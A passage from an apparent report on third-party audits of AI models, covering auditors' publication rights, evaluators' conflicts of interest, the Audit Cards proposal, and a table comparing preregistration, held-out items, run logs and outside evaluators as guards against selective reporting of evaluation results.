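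Publication rights determine whether the public learns the results of an audit. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto one of METR's reviews, though it never used it. A better contract would let the company correct factual errors and remove dangerous details, but let the auditor publish its conclusion whatever it was. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator.

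The case for auditing rests largely on experience in other industries, such as financial reporting and product testing. That experience shows that companies can safely open confidential records to outsiders, but it is weaker evidence that audits would reduce selective reporting by AI developers. In the clearest AI example so far, METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found an uncertainty that the public version had left out. Several of the proposal's authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field's growth as well as unusual knowledge of it.

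Outside evaluators also make choices after seeing data, and they have interests of their own. A nonprofit may get more attention for an alarming result, while a testing firm may fear losing access if it reports one. Outside evaluators should therefore register their plans and list their runs too. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues, would have evaluators publish the context readers need to judge an audit. A card covers who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important parts of this context, such as conflicts of interest and the kind of access. A card would show whether a developer had paid for an audit or could veto it, but it would not reveal an audit that the developer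 kept private.

The table compares these devices with preregistration on four ways an evaluation can mislead. The entries apply when the people running each device do their job.

| Device | Changing the analysis after seeing results | Hiding a run | Testing before committing | Choosing a poor measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public preregistration | Exposes it, if someone compares plan and report | Exposes only registered studies that go unreported | No protection | No protection |
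| Registered report | Exposes it, and reviewers can reject a vague plan | Removes much of the motive, since acceptance comes before the results | No protection | Reviewers can object |
| Preregistration for the next model | Exposes it, if someone compares plan and report | Exposes only registered studies that go unreported | Prevents it for outsiders, but not for the model's developer | No protection |
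| Held-out items with limited feedback | Prevents it where the host fixes the scoring | No protection unless the host publishes all scores | Prevents it while the items stay secret | No protection |
| Ban on withdrawing scores | Prevents it where the host fixes the scoring | Prevents it on that leaderboard only | No protection against private tests elsewhere | No protection |
| Tamper-evident log of all runs | Shows when the scoring changed | Exposes it for runs inside the logged system | Exposes it for runs inside the logged system | No protection |
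| Published hash of a plan | Exposes it once the plan is open | No protection unless the developer must open every plan | No protection | No protection |
| Specification curve | Shows how much the listed choices matter | No protection | No protection | Shows disagreement among the listed measures |
| Outside evaluator | Prevents it by the developer, but the evaluator needs a plan too | Exposes it, given access to logs and the right to publish | Prevents it if the evaluator writes new items | Helps if the evaluator chooses the test |
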